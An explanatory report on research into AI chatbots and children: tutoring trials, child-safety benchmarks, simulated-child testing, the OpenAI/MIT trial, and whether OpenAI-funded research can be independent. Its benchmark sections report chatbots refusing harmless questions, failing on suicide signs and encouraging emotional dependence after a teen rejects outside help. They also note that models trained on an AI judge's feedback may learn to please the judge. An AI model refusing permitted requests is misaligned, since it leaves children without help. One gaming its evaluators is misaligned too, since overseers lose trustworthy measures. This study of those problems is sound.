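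After eight weeks, the Gemini classes were 0.26 standard deviations ahead in math, a gain that would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The researchers equate this to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The figure in years is large because the conversion implies that a typical year in those countries adds only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations. The estimate is also imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

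Students showed little sign of using Gemini to avoid work. Only 5% of conversations focused on getting direct answers, and Gemini gave a direct solution in about 2% of its messages. Teachers reported that students rushed to class and asked for more time. Some of that excitement may have come from novelty, which an eight-week trial can't separate from lasting interest.

Google was testing its own product, but it took good precautions. It registered its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and score the tests. The firm calculated the scores without knowing which students had used Gemini. However, the study compared ordinary lessons with a whole package, in which students had Gemini and tablets or computers, worked in pairs and followed lessons that their teachers had prepared in a new way. The researchers write that the program is "not a technological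 fix" and call the teachers' part essential.

The second trial ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned grade levels within each school to either the learning website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, or their usual remedial math sessions. The students were behind in math when they entered the program and were scheduled for daily sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. Khanmigo asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Math scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year. The estimated gain for a student who took part for the whole second year was 0.14 standard deviations.

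Those gains resemble what earlier studies found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor, possibly because students made little use of Khanmigo. According to the chat records, almost every student tried it, but the typical student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

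The trials differed in more than the chatbot, so they don't show that Gemini teaches four times as well as Khanmigo. In Sierra Leone, the teacher made the chatbot part of the lesson, whereas in Tennessee it was a button beside the exercise that students could ignore. The comparison groups also differed, since many of the Tennessee students without Khanmigo were using other math software. The trials suggest that giving students access to a tutor achieves little if they don't use it, and that teachers can do a lot to make sure they do.

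*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a smaller British trial with 165 students in five secondary schools. An AI drafted the tutor's messages, and a human expert checked and could revise each one before the student saw it. According to Oreopoulos and Low's summary, students did at least as well in these sessions as with a human tutor alone. Because an expert was there to catch mistakes, the trial is better evidence about AI as an assistant to tutors than about a child alone with a chatbot at home.

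### Children with disabilities or little other support

AI could matter most to children who now get the least help. A chatbot can put a difficult text into simpler words for a child with a learning disability, or describe a picture to a child who is blind. It can explain the same step as many times as a child needs. Some of these children may also be more exposed to the risks, for instance if they find it harder to notice when a confident-sounding answer is wrong.

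In the Tennessee trial's comparison group, about 27% of the records came from students with a disability that qualified them for special education, and about 11% came from students with dyslexia. Oreopoulos and Low compared the program's effects across several student characteristics and found no clear differences, but they could have detected only large ones. It is therefore unclear whether Khanmigo helps students with dyslexia more or less than it helps their classmates.

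Low cost is the strongest argument for AI where other support is missing. Intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student per year, while the Tennessee program cost about $15. Even a small gain could be worthwhile at that price. In Sierra Leone, where schools lack qualified teachers, especially in rural areas, a chatbot may be the only source of individual explanations.

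But in Sierra Leone, the students who were already good at math gained the most. The benefit was 0.195 larger for each standard deviation higher a student started. Taken literally, this means that a student one standard deviation below the average gained only about 0.06, while a student one standard deviation above it gained about 0.45. The researchers suspect that a lack of motivation, reading skills and digital skills held the weaker students back. A tool can therefore raise a school's average while widening the gap between its students, which the average alone would not show.

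Whether teens benefit from a chatbot's emotional support may also depend on what other help they have. A chatbot may be a poor substitute for a trusted aunt, but it may be better than nothing for a teen who has nobody or has been waiting months to see a counselor, provided that it responds safely and encourages the teen to find a person to talk to. OpenAI's grant to Telefono Azzurro for an AI-based wellbeing platform is based on that hope. An evaluation would need to record what other help each teen had, because the same conversation could help one teen and leave another worse off.

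### Long-term effects and younger children

The studies differ in whom they followed, and for how long.

| Study | Participants | Outcome | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 2,405 people in the US, average age 38 | Judgments and intentions in a conflict | A single session |
| *Making AI Tutoring Productive* | More than 6,000 US middle school students | Math | A test one week later |
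| *Teaching with Gemini* | 1,763 students in Sierra Leone, aged 13 or older | Math | Eight weeks |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Students in remedial math in 18 US middle schools | Math | Two school years |

Even the longest of these trials mainly measured progress within each school term. None can show whether a student who learns algebra with an AI tutor at 13 is better or worse at mathematics at 18. The experiments on flattery also don't show whether people who felt less like apologizing that day later lost friends.

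Longer studies are also difficult because chatbots change while the research is under way. Google updated the model behind Gemini during the last weeks of its trial in Sierra Leone, and let the classes use the new version because ordinary schools would have done the same. A five-year study of children would span many such updates, and its results might describe chatbots that no longer exist. Chatbots are also too new for any adult to have grown up with them from early childhood. A child who was six when ChatGPT came out is only ten now.

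Children under 13 are the other large gap. The Tennessee trial probably included some, since American middle schools usually take students from about 11 to 14, but it measured math scores, not friendships or wellbeing. OpenAI has described its app as suitable from 12 or 13, depending on the classification. Younger children may still use it by giving a false age or borrowing a parent's account, and a researcher studying the company's records would then count them as teens or adults.

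Results from teens are a weak substitute for research on younger children. A fourteen-year-old generally knows that a chatbot is a program, even while confiding in it, but a five-year-old may believe that a talking toy is alive and will be sad if left alone. The French commission names AI toys as a new source of vulnerability. A parent can't learn from a trial of math tutoring for 13-year-olds whether such a toy helps a small child learn to speak, or whether it makes the child talk less to brothers and sisters.

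## How shared tools could measure AI's effects on children

Researchers can't measure a child's emotional dependence on a chatbot as directly as her weight or reading speed. They first have to build a tool, often a questionnaire, and a mistake at any stage of building it can produce scores that are precise but mean very little.

### From a notion to a number

Measuring emotional dependence on chatbots starts with a narrow definition. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) limits it to distress at separation from a chatbot and a feeling of needing it, and measures compulsive use and contact with other people separately. A tool that only counted hours would classify a fifteen-year-old who spends three hours every evening writing a fantasy novel with ChatGPT as dependent, even if she didn't miss it at all on vacation.

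Next, researchers write items, which are statements that a child can rate. One might be "I feel upset when I can't talk to the chatbot", with answers from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The child's score is the average of their answers to perhaps eight items. Before relying on the items, researchers ask some children to explain each one in their own words. If a nine-year-old thinks the chatbot item is about the tablet's battery running out, the researchers reword it.

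Researchers must then check that the tool is reliable, meaning that it gives the same result when nothing has changed. They can give the same children the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, and compare the scores. In the standard theory, each score is the child's true level plus random error, and reliability is the share of the variation between children's scores that comes from true differences. A reliability of 1 means there is no error, while 0.6 means that error accounts for 40% of the variation.

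When people or AI models grade chatbot replies, reliability also means agreement between graders. Raw agreement can mislead because some of it happens by chance. Suppose two graders each mark 90% of replies as safe. They would agree on 82% of replies even if they assigned those marks at random. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement from actual agreement, then dividing by the largest possible improvement over chance. If the two graders agree on 91% of replies, their kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.5.

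A reliable tool can still measure the wrong thing, so researchers also test its validity, the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure, against other evidence. For example, children who score high on a chatbot dependence questionnaire should find a weekend without the chatbot harder than other children do. If the scores rise and fall almost exactly with loneliness, the questionnaire is probably measuring loneliness instead.

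Finally, two children who are equally dependent should get the same score whatever their age or language. Suppose an item reads "I miss the chatbot", and a translator picks a verb for "miss" that people in one country use only for family. Fewer children there will agree with the item, so they will look less dependent than they are. Statisticians look for such items by comparing children who have similar total scores but speak different languages. If one group agrees with an item much less often, the item probably works differently in that language. Young children may need pictures or an interview instead of a five-point scale. Researchers can link the two versions by giving both to some children whose ages fall in between.

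### What sharing a tool adds

Suppose ten teams in ten countries each study 300 teens, and each team writes its own questionnaire. If dependence on chatbots looks higher in Kenya than in Spain, nobody can tell whether the teens differ or the questionnaires do. If all ten teams use the same well-tested questionnaire, they can compare countries and combine their data into one study of 3,000 teens. The larger study could detect effects too small for any one team to find and would include more teens from small groups, such as those who are blind. Repeating the questionnaire every year would show whether dependence changes as companies replace their chatbots.

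If the shared tool has a flaw, it will affect all ten studies, and the resulting error may look like a finding that ten teams have confirmed. Teams can guard against this by adding a second measure of their own, such as interviews with some of the teens.

### Benchmarks for chatbots

Some tools test the chatbot without involving any child, which makes them much faster and cheaper than questionnaires that study the child. The most common is a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and scoring rules that researchers can run on many AI models.

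Several child-safety benchmarks appeared in 2025. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) collected questions a child might innocently ask, such as whether a phone can be recharged in the microwave. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) rewrote prompts from adult safety tests and other sources for two age groups. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tried to cover all ages from birth to 18. Two newer benchmarks grade the quality of replies in more detail: KIDBench, from *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026), and *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Each benchmark uses its own scale, so the results below can't be ranked against one another.

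| Benchmark | Ages | Size | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinorBench | Children, mostly described to the model as 12 | 299 questions | Share of questions refused | 4.3% to 97.0% for the same model, depending on its instructions |
| Safe-Child-LLM | 7 to 17 | 200 prompts | Human raters mark replies safe or harmful, and from 0 to 5 | 71.5% to 95.0% safe replies, depending on the model |
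| SproutBench | 0 to 18 | 1,283 prompts | 0 to 5 on six qualities | Model averages from 3.26 to 4.61 |
| KIDBench | 7 to 11 | 500 questions and 100 longer scenarios | An AI judge gives 1 to 5 on six qualities | 2.74 to 3.31 with no sign of a child, above 3.8 with the age stated |
| SAFE-Teen | 13 to 17 | 983 versions of 106 scenarios | An AI judge applies 22 criteria | 43.3% failures, or 24.9% with instructions about teens |

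MinorBench shows how much a benchmark's results depend on its scoring rule. Khoo and colleagues, who work for Singapore's Government Technology Agency, tested six models with four sets of background instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini refused 4.3% of the questions when told to act as a "teaching assistant chatbot for children", and 97.0% when told to help 12-year-olds with math and answer nothing irrelevant. The researchers then added a reminder to keep replies safe and appropriate for a 12-year-old, and the refusal rate fell for all six models.

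The models had probably been refusing because the questions weren't about math, and the reminder about safety probably led them to give some careful answers instead. The benchmark counts any substantial answer as "unsafe compliance", so every model could score worse without becoming more dangerous. For example, a gentle and correct explanation of why phones don't belong in microwaves would lower a model's score. The refusal rate is easy to compute, but it is a doubtful measure of safety.

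*Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) points out that a refusal can also leave a child worse off. A girl who asks whether it is her fault that her uncle touches her needs an answer. Jiao and colleagues tried to capture such differences with six labels, from a strong refusal with helpful advice (0) to active encouragement of harm (5). But a bare "I can't help with that" gets a 1, while their example of a 2 is a reply that many parents would prefer. In that example, a child wants to skip school undetected, and the reply mentions that school can be stressful and asks whether something is bothering the child.

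The mix of prompts matters too. In Safe-Child-LLM, 38 of the 100 prompts for younger children concern illegal activities and none concern self-harm.

SproutBench is larger, but its six scores carry less information than they seem to. A single underlying factor explains about 90% of the differences between the 47 models that Xing and colleagues tested, so a model that does well on one quality usually does well on nearly all of them. The documentation also lists prompt counts that add up to 1,186 instead of 1,283, and it names child psychologists as the scorers in one place and an AI model in another. A research network would need to resolve these inconsistencies before adopting the benchmark.

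KIDBench tests whether models adapt to a child. Arif and colleagues, whose work OpenAI partly funded, asked each question in three ways: with no sign that a child was asking, with hints such as a mention of a school friend, and with an instruction giving the child's age as 7 to 11. Average scores rose by 0.89 points with the hints and by 1.67 with the age. KORA, a project that publishes child-safety tests, found the same pattern. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that every model improved when told the child's age, by 26 points on average. SAFE-Teen also shows the pattern. Because three separate tests agree, this is one of the firmer findings in the field. A benchmark that always states the child's age will therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is when the age isn't given.

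Models' scores can also vary by language. Arif and colleagues translated their questions into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu, and scores were significantly lower in Urdu than in the other languages. Some strong models did as well in Urdu as in English, but several small ones did much worse, which an English-only benchmark would not have shown. Cohere Labs' *Talking to a 4-Year-Old* covers 23 languages with 2,312 prompts, about 100 per language, which is enough to reveal large gaps but few smaller ones.

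A benchmark can also test how chatbots respond to adults who may endanger children. The 500 prompts in *CAREBench* (2026) include requests for help manipulating or impersonating a child, which a chatbot could handle badly even if it is kind and careful with every young user.

### Simulated children

Testing a chatbot with single questions misses problems that develop over a conversation, so researchers have an AI model play a child, following a profile and replying to whatever the chatbot writes. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) used 1,200 such conversations and found safety scores up to 11.5% lower with simulated young children than with adolescents.

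SAFE-Teen is the most careful version so far. Twelve clinicians wrote or helped develop its scenarios and criteria, and the researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. When a conversation reached a turning point, they copied it and continued each copy with a different reply from the simulated teen. If the chatbot suggested talking to a parent, for instance, the teen agreed in one copy and declined in the other. The copies were identical up to that point, so a consistent difference afterward must come from the teen's reply.

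These comparisons revealed a weakness that single questions could not. After the teen declined outside help, the failure rate on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points. When the teen pushed back on a chatbot's refusal to diagnose a mental illness, the failure rate on that criterion rose by 11.8 points. Telling the chatbot that it was talking to a teen, and how to behave, nearly eliminated the increase for emotional dependence but left most of the increase for diagnosis. With or without these instructions, chatbots failed 52% of the time on indirect signs of suicide risk.

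Mock and colleagues count a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any of the copies, so adding copies gives it more chances to fail. The headline failure rate of 43.3% is therefore not the chance that a teen will get a bad reply. Improvements can also be partial. With the instructions, failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but replies that only partly met the standard rose from 42% to 67%.

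Other tests examine the apps that children use. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* describes a test in which simulated children aged 10 to 17 talked to 11 apps on their normal settings. An AI judge gave a failing grade to 47% of the 1,144 conversations. KORA also checks each app's sign-up process, settings and privacy policy, and found that these often looked safer than the conversations. Testing an app is closer to a child's experience than testing the model behind it, because the company may add its own filters or instructions.

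### How far to trust the simulations and the scores

Simulated children may not sound like real ones. Human raters reviewed a sample of KIDBench's simulated questions and found 70% clearly childlike, 26% slightly off and 4% not childlike at all. In SAFE-Teen, clinicians rated the simulated teen "very realistic" or "mostly realistic", but Mock and colleagues did not ask any teens to rate it. Comparing the simulations with recordings of real conversations, used with the families' permission, would be a better check.

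The AI judge is another source of error. Mock and colleagues had ten clinicians review 30 conversations and found that their judge matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of decisions. Most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 decisions about how good the reply was, agreement was more modest, at 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Arif and colleagues did not directly compare their judge's scores with expert scores, so a KIDBench score of 4.98 out of 5 mainly shows that one AI model rated another's answers highly.

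Chatbots can also answer the same question differently each time. After the American nonprofit Common Sense Media published test results critical of Google's AI search, Google replied that it could not recreate the findings, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). Common Sense Media argued that this variability was itself a problem when the stakes were so high. Both positions are reasonable, because if a search tool gives a dangerous answer once in twenty tries, a company that tries five times will probably miss it, while many children will still get that answer. A shared protocol should fix the number of repetitions and require testers to report how often failures occur.

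Publishing a benchmark also creates a problem, because companies can train on it. Arif and colleagues trained their own model with feedback from their AI judge, and they warn that part of its improvement may come from learning what that judge scores highly. Mock and colleagues withhold their full scenarios because the content is sensitive, and withholding them also makes them harder to train on. A network could publish its method and some examples but keep a separate set of prompts secret.

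KORA acknowledges that even a low score indicates only a risk, so researchers also need tools that study children.

### Surveys, usage logs and long-term studies

Surveys are the simplest way to study children themselves. One survey can cover many chatbots, as well as things that no chatbot records, such as friendships at school. But teens forget how long they chatted and may hide what embarrasses them.

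Companies hold usage logs, which record what people did rather than what they remember doing. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and MIT researchers used these logs to study how often conversations contained emotional cues. Most users were neutral or focused on a task, and a small group of heavy users accounted for much of the emotional content. A survey of ordinary size might have included hardly any of them.

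Logs can be hard to interpret without information about the user. Khoo and colleagues analyzed 26,525 prompts from a chatbot that several teachers used with their classes. Many of the prompts were sexual questions, and one student asked, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" But the logs contained no student IDs, so the researchers couldn't tell whether, say, fifty worrying messages came from fifty children or one. Giving each student a random code would have solved this without revealing names, although children may still identify themselves in what they write.

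Long-term studies follow the same children over months or years, which helps show whether loneliness or heavy chatbot use came first. If lonely 12-year-olds become heavy users by 14, but heavy users do not become lonelier, loneliness is probably the cause rather than the result. These studies are expensive, and the families who drop out are often those with the most problems. Something else, such as a divorce, may also have made a child both lonelier and more eager to chat.

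### The OpenAI and MIT trial

A randomized trial deals with such hidden causes by assigning people to groups by chance. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each group had one of three kinds of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice). The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, and analyzed more than 300,000 messages.

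With time spent held equal, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot at the end than people who used text. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent. The effects were small. Loneliness, for example, differed by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

The study's design gives the weakest support to its most widely quoted result, that people who used ChatGPT longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but participants decided how much longer than five minutes to chat, and lonelier people may have chosen to stay longer. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start helps, but it can't rule out that something like a bad week at work made someone both lonelier and more talkative.

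The trial also lacked a comparison group that used no chatbot, so it can compare voice with text but can't show whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier than not using it. Loneliness fell slightly overall during the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain this. The average dependence score after the first week was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the questionnaire could barely register any further decrease.

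### What would change with minors

The participants' average age was about 40, and nearly half had full-time jobs. To repeat the trial with teens, the team would have to check all four scales again. School vacations could also affect the teens' results even more than holidays affected the adults' results.

Researchers who study children normally need a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement. This protects children but can distort the sample, because a teen who confides in a chatbot about her violent father is unlikely to ask him to sign a form. Ethics boards can sometimes waive parental permission for low-risk studies, but they would be much less likely to waive it for a month-long experiment.

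Teens' messages to an AI can include friends' secrets as well as their own. Researchers could have software label each message (for example, "asks for comfort") and then delete the text. That would protect privacy, but nobody could later check whether the labels were right. The researchers would also need to decide in advance what parents can see. A teen who expects his mother to read the transcripts will write different messages, so the study would not measure how he normally uses AI.

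**Ethics.** Researchers can't knowingly assign a lonely 13-year-old to a chatbot they expect to harm her. They could instead compare a company's current chatbot with a version designed to be safer, or help some willing teens cut down on chatbot use and compare them with others who continue as usual. Someone must respond quickly if a participant writes about suicide. This help will affect the results, but withholding it to protect the data would be indefensible. An independent group should be able to stop the trial early if one version appears to be harming participants.

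The trial is therefore more useful as an example of how to combine tools than as a design to copy. Its companion study on ChatGPT use describes logs and randomized trials as highly complementary, since logs show what people do on their own and trials test what causes a change. A similar project for teens could start with a survey and donated chat histories before moving on to a trial of a safer design.

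### Three figures from the French debate

In November 2026, three statistics about young people and AI circulated in France alongside the expert commission's report. Le Courrier de France, an AI-written newspaper, traced each one to its source study. If its details are right, the error in each figure arose at a different stage of measurement.

According to Le Courrier de France, an Élysée web page stated that chatbot use would reduce cognitive faculties by around 55%. In the study behind that figure, 54 adults in Boston wrote essays for 20 minutes while electrodes on their heads recorded electrical activity (a method called EEG). The study measured how much information passed between brain regions, which differed by up to 55% between two of its three groups.

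This is a problem of validity, because less traffic between brain regions during a task may only mean that the task took less effort. A cyclist's heart beats more slowly when she takes the bus, but that doesn't mean her heart is weaker. The study did not measure a loss of ability and included no children, and the researchers themselves reject the word "damage". The words "up to" also mean that the figure is the largest difference, not a typical one.

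The claim that 92% of teens spend too much time on AI tools comes from a survey of 764 young people who already used them. The figure counts anyone who overused at least one of four types of tool. For ChatGPT and similar chatbots alone, it was 45%.

The 92% figure is high mostly because it counts teens who overused any one of four types of tool. If 45% of people overused each type, and overusing one had no connection with overusing another, 91% would overuse at least one. Real habits are not so independent, but the example shows how easily an "any of four" rule can turn a minority for each tool into nearly everybody overall. The commission cautioned that the figure was not a clinical indicator, so it doesn't mean that 92% of teens have an addiction.

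Le Courrier de France reports that the figure of 10.6% for French pupils dependent on AI rests on 11 of the 107 young people an association questioned. Eleven of 107 is 10.3%, while 11 of 104 would be 10.6%, so perhaps three people skipped the question.

The larger problem is the small sample. Of the 107 pupils, 11 is about 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 17%. Even that range assumes that the association picked pupils at random from all over France. If it questioned those who came to its workshops on screen use, the error could be much larger, and it would be impossible to calculate from the 107 answers alone.

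None of this shows that AI is harmless to French teens. Researchers with better tools could find a serious problem, and a government would then have a figure that the cited study supports.

### An illustration: what an unreliable questionnaire costs

The following example is hypothetical, not a known plan for the $2 million. Suppose researchers want to know whether a safer chatbot reduces emotional dependence in children. They randomly give half of the children the safer version and the other half the usual one, and want to detect a difference as small as 0.1 standard deviations. An effect this small could still matter if millions of children use the chatbot.

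Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect if it is real. With the standard 5% limit on false alarms, the number of children needed in each group is about 15.7 divided by the square of the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. For a difference of 0.1, that is 15.7 / 0.01, or about 1,570 children per group.

That calculation assumes a perfect questionnaire. With a reliability of 0.6, random error spreads the scores out, so the measured effect shrinks to 0.1 times the square root of 0.6, or about 0.077 standard deviations. Each group then needs about 2,616 children.

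| | Perfect reliability | Reliability of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference the study would see | 0.1 standard deviations | About 0.077 |
| Children per group | About 1,570 | About 2,616 |
| Children in total | About 3,140 | About 5,232 |
| Cost at an assumed $100 per child | About $314,000 | About $523,000 |

The weaker questionnaire adds about $209,000 to the cost of this study. With $2 million, a funder could pay for six such trials using the perfect questionnaire but only three using the weaker one. No real questionnaire is perfect, but raising reliability from 0.6 to 0.8 would save about $131,000 per trial. Spending $100,000 on better items could therefore save more than it cost in the first trial that used them, and later teams could use them for free.

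The real costs would probably be higher because some children drop out. Researchers also need more children if they assign whole classes instead of individuals, because classmates tend to resemble one another. A large sample doesn't make a questionnaire valid. If the items measure loneliness instead of dependence, surveying 5,232 children will only measure loneliness more precisely.

### Which tools the research network plans

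OpenAI has not named any questionnaire, benchmark or trial that the network will develop. Some testing of chatbots seems likely, judging by the French briefing and the charter's annex on evaluation methods.

UNICEF, a founding member of the children's coalition, also promotes such tests. Its *Putting children at the centre of independent AI evaluation* (2026) describes a push at the UN General Assembly for a global AI evaluation system that puts children first. The network could draw on that work, but UNICEF did not present it as the network's plan.

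The network could adopt KIDBench or SAFE-Teen, or write its own benchmark in more languages. It could also develop a questionnaire on emotional dependence or a standard way for families to donate chat histories. It has announced no long-term study of children and no successor to the OpenAI and MIT trial.

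## Can research paid for by an AI company be independent?

OpenAI will have paid for some of the tools the research network builds, and it sells one of the chatbots those tools are likely to measure. The company already runs three other grant programs on mental health and young people, and their terms show how it funds research when it sets the rules alone.

### OpenAI's other grants

| Program | Amount | Recipients | Who selects them | Main terms |
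|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and mental health, December 2025 | Up to $2 million | OpenAI has told the winners but did not name them in its update | OpenAI researchers and experts | Projects should produce something usable, such as a data set or a scoring guide |
| Youth and wellbeing in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, January 2026 | €500,000 | 12 named organizations | OpenAI | Open to charities as well as research organizations |
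| Teen development, September 2026 | Up to $5 million | No names found | OpenAI staff and advisers | Up to $1 million each; publication encouraged but optional |
| The pledge, November 2026 | $2 million | The research network | Not stated | The charter's promises on conclusions and publication |

OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) drew more than 1,000 applications. The company wanted results that could inform its own safety work, such as findings on slang about mental health that its filters may miss. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Launches Up To $2 Million Research Grant Program* (2025) lists guidelines for how a chatbot should talk with adolescents among the suggested topics.

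OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and wellbeing in EMEA* lists 12 projects in the €500,000 program, of which about five are research or evaluation. The British charity Mental Health Innovations, for instance, is evaluating how well chatbots direct people to crisis services. Most of the others provide training or services, such as Teen Turn's AI lessons for girls from disadvantaged backgrounds in Ireland. Zhang (2026) gives a range of €25,000 to €100,000 per award, and the average is about €42,000.

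The teen program is the OpenAI program most similar to the pledge. OpenAI told applicants that it would notify the winners by 13 November, the day after it announced the pledge, and it does not appear to have published any names since. It had not promised to publish them, so the lack of a public list doesn't mean that the program is late. OpenAI has named the recipients of other funding. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) lists several winners of a policy research program, including the American Enterprise Institute and the Progressive Policy Institute. OpenAI gave that program $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, so the announced total for OpenAI's research support can include its own products.

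### How large the sums are

The four programs in the table total roughly $9.5 million. In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was more than $20 billion. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $2 million in about 53 minutes and $9.5 million in a little over four hours. Its revenue has probably grown since then.

Revenue is a rough measure, because most of it goes to running costs. OpenAI's other gifts are a better guide to its priorities. In October it pledged $5 million toward a $15 million effort to pay mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). That $5 million is two and a half times its pledge to the children's network.

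The teen grants come from the company itself, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, gives far more. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for health data, and the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes a commitment to invest at least $1 billion within a year across several fields. The Foundation could easily afford a larger program on children.

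Public spending on AI and children is hard to total because it is scattered across agencies and often sits inside broader programs. One large American study gives an idea of the scale. In 2020 the US National Institutes of Health renewed its Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, which follows almost 12,000 young people, with $290 million over seven years. That is about $41 million a year, so OpenAI's pledge would pay for two and a half weeks of the study. The study is unusually expensive because it includes brain scans, and screen use is only one of many influences on development that it covers. Still, it shows that governments can fund long-term research on children at a far higher level than any of OpenAI's youth programs.

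### Six decisions that affect independence

A funder can influence research through decisions about which questions to study, who studies them, what data they can use, how they analyze it, what they publish and whether their funding is renewed. The two charter promises that OpenAI reports, on control over conclusions and on publication, cover about two of these six decisions. The charter's annexes may cover others.

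| Decision | Do the two promises cover it? | Terms of the September teen grants |
|---|---|---|
| The question | No | Researchers propose questions within topics that OpenAI chose |
| The choice of researchers | No | OpenAI staff and advisers choose |
| Access to data | No, although the French briefing on the charter mentioned it | OpenAI offers no company data |
| The analysis | Mostly, since conclusions depend on it | Researchers propose their own methods |
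| Publication | Yes | OpenAI encourages it but doesn't require it |
| Renewal of funding | No | OpenAI makes no commitment beyond the grant |

SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a blog post about the teen grants, focuses on the choice of research question. It contrasts research on which design features help teens with research on whether a chatbot built to keep people engaged can be safe for a fifteen-year-old at all, and only the second kind threatens the product. For example, one team could test whether the "quiet hours" setting in ChatGPT's version for teens helps them sleep, while another could test whether teens sleep better with no chatbot in the bedroom. Both are good questions, but a company has more reason to fund the first.

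OpenAI left room for unfavorable findings. Its topics include the potential impacts of AI on teens' lives, and reviewers are supposed to consider whether a project can produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favorable to providers of AI products." But they also consider how well a project complements OpenAI's internal research, and they may prefer projects that involve ChatGPT. A study of teens who have stopped using chatbots would probably score worse on both criteria, even though those teens could be a very useful comparison group.

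The choice of researchers can bias a whole field without anyone behaving dishonestly. Suppose ten teams want to study chatbots and loneliness, and five use methods that usually find harm while five use methods that usually don't. If a company funds one team from the first group and four from the second, about 80% of the studies it pays for will find no harm. The company will still have kept both of the charter's promises, because every team controlled its conclusions and published its results. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner described this mechanism in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). In their model, scientists whose methods happen to suit the industry get more money and produce more papers, and others then copy their methods.

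The charter has stronger publication rules than OpenAI's own program. A team with a teen grant has to send OpenAI a final report but doesn't have to publish its results. SmarterArticles notes that OpenAI doesn't guarantee a right to publish either. Winners may also have to sign a grant agreement, which could grant or deny that right.

OpenAI wants an interim update in the first quarter of 2027, with early findings "where appropriate". The SmarterArticles blog post also argues that this timetable leaves time only for surveys, interviews or work on existing data. That goes too far, because a team in the middle of a two-year study could send a progress report without findings. Still, a researcher who wants to impress the funder early has a reason to choose a quick project.

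A psychologist whose two assistants depend on OpenAI's money may soften a paragraph without being asked, because she knows the company will probably hold another competition and hopes to win another grant. The mental health program drew more than 1,000 applicants for $2 million, so OpenAI could turn down a critic the next time without giving a reason, and nobody could tell whether the criticism had played a part.

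### The argument against company funding

The objection to company money is often left as a suspicion. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. OpenAI gains or loses money depending on what the research finds.
2. Its funding gives it ways to influence the findings.
3. Funders in this position tend to get results that favor them.
4. Readers cannot detect the bias and correct for it.

If all four are true, research that OpenAI pays for deserves less trust than similar research with other funding.

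OpenAI has a financial stake in what the research finds. A finding that ChatGPT makes teens dependent could help the families suing the company, and it could lead to laws that keep some teens off the product. But OpenAI also benefits from learning about a dangerous flaw early, because it can fix the flaw before a child is hurt and a family sues. OpenAI may therefore want accurate findings for its own use but prefer to keep some of them private, which makes the charter's promise on publication more valuable.

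How much influence the money brings depends on the six decisions. The premise clearly applies to the September teen grants, where the company's own panel picks the winners. Whether it applies to the pledge depends on who chooses the network's projects and who holds its money, which is not yet known.

The last premise is weaker for measurement tools than for most research, because anyone can read a questionnaire and spot a leading question, or rerun a benchmark and check the scores. A reader who inspects MinorBench, for example, can tell that it penalizes a helpful answer as heavily as a dangerous one. But inspection doesn't reveal which tools were never funded. If the network produced flawless tests of violent content and none of emotional dependence, parents would still get a misleading picture.

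Whether funders really get more favorable results is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from medicine.

### The funding effect in medicine

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 systematic review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the Cochrane Collaboration, combines 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to report that the product worked. If 50 out of 100 independent studies favored a drug, we would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies to favor it.

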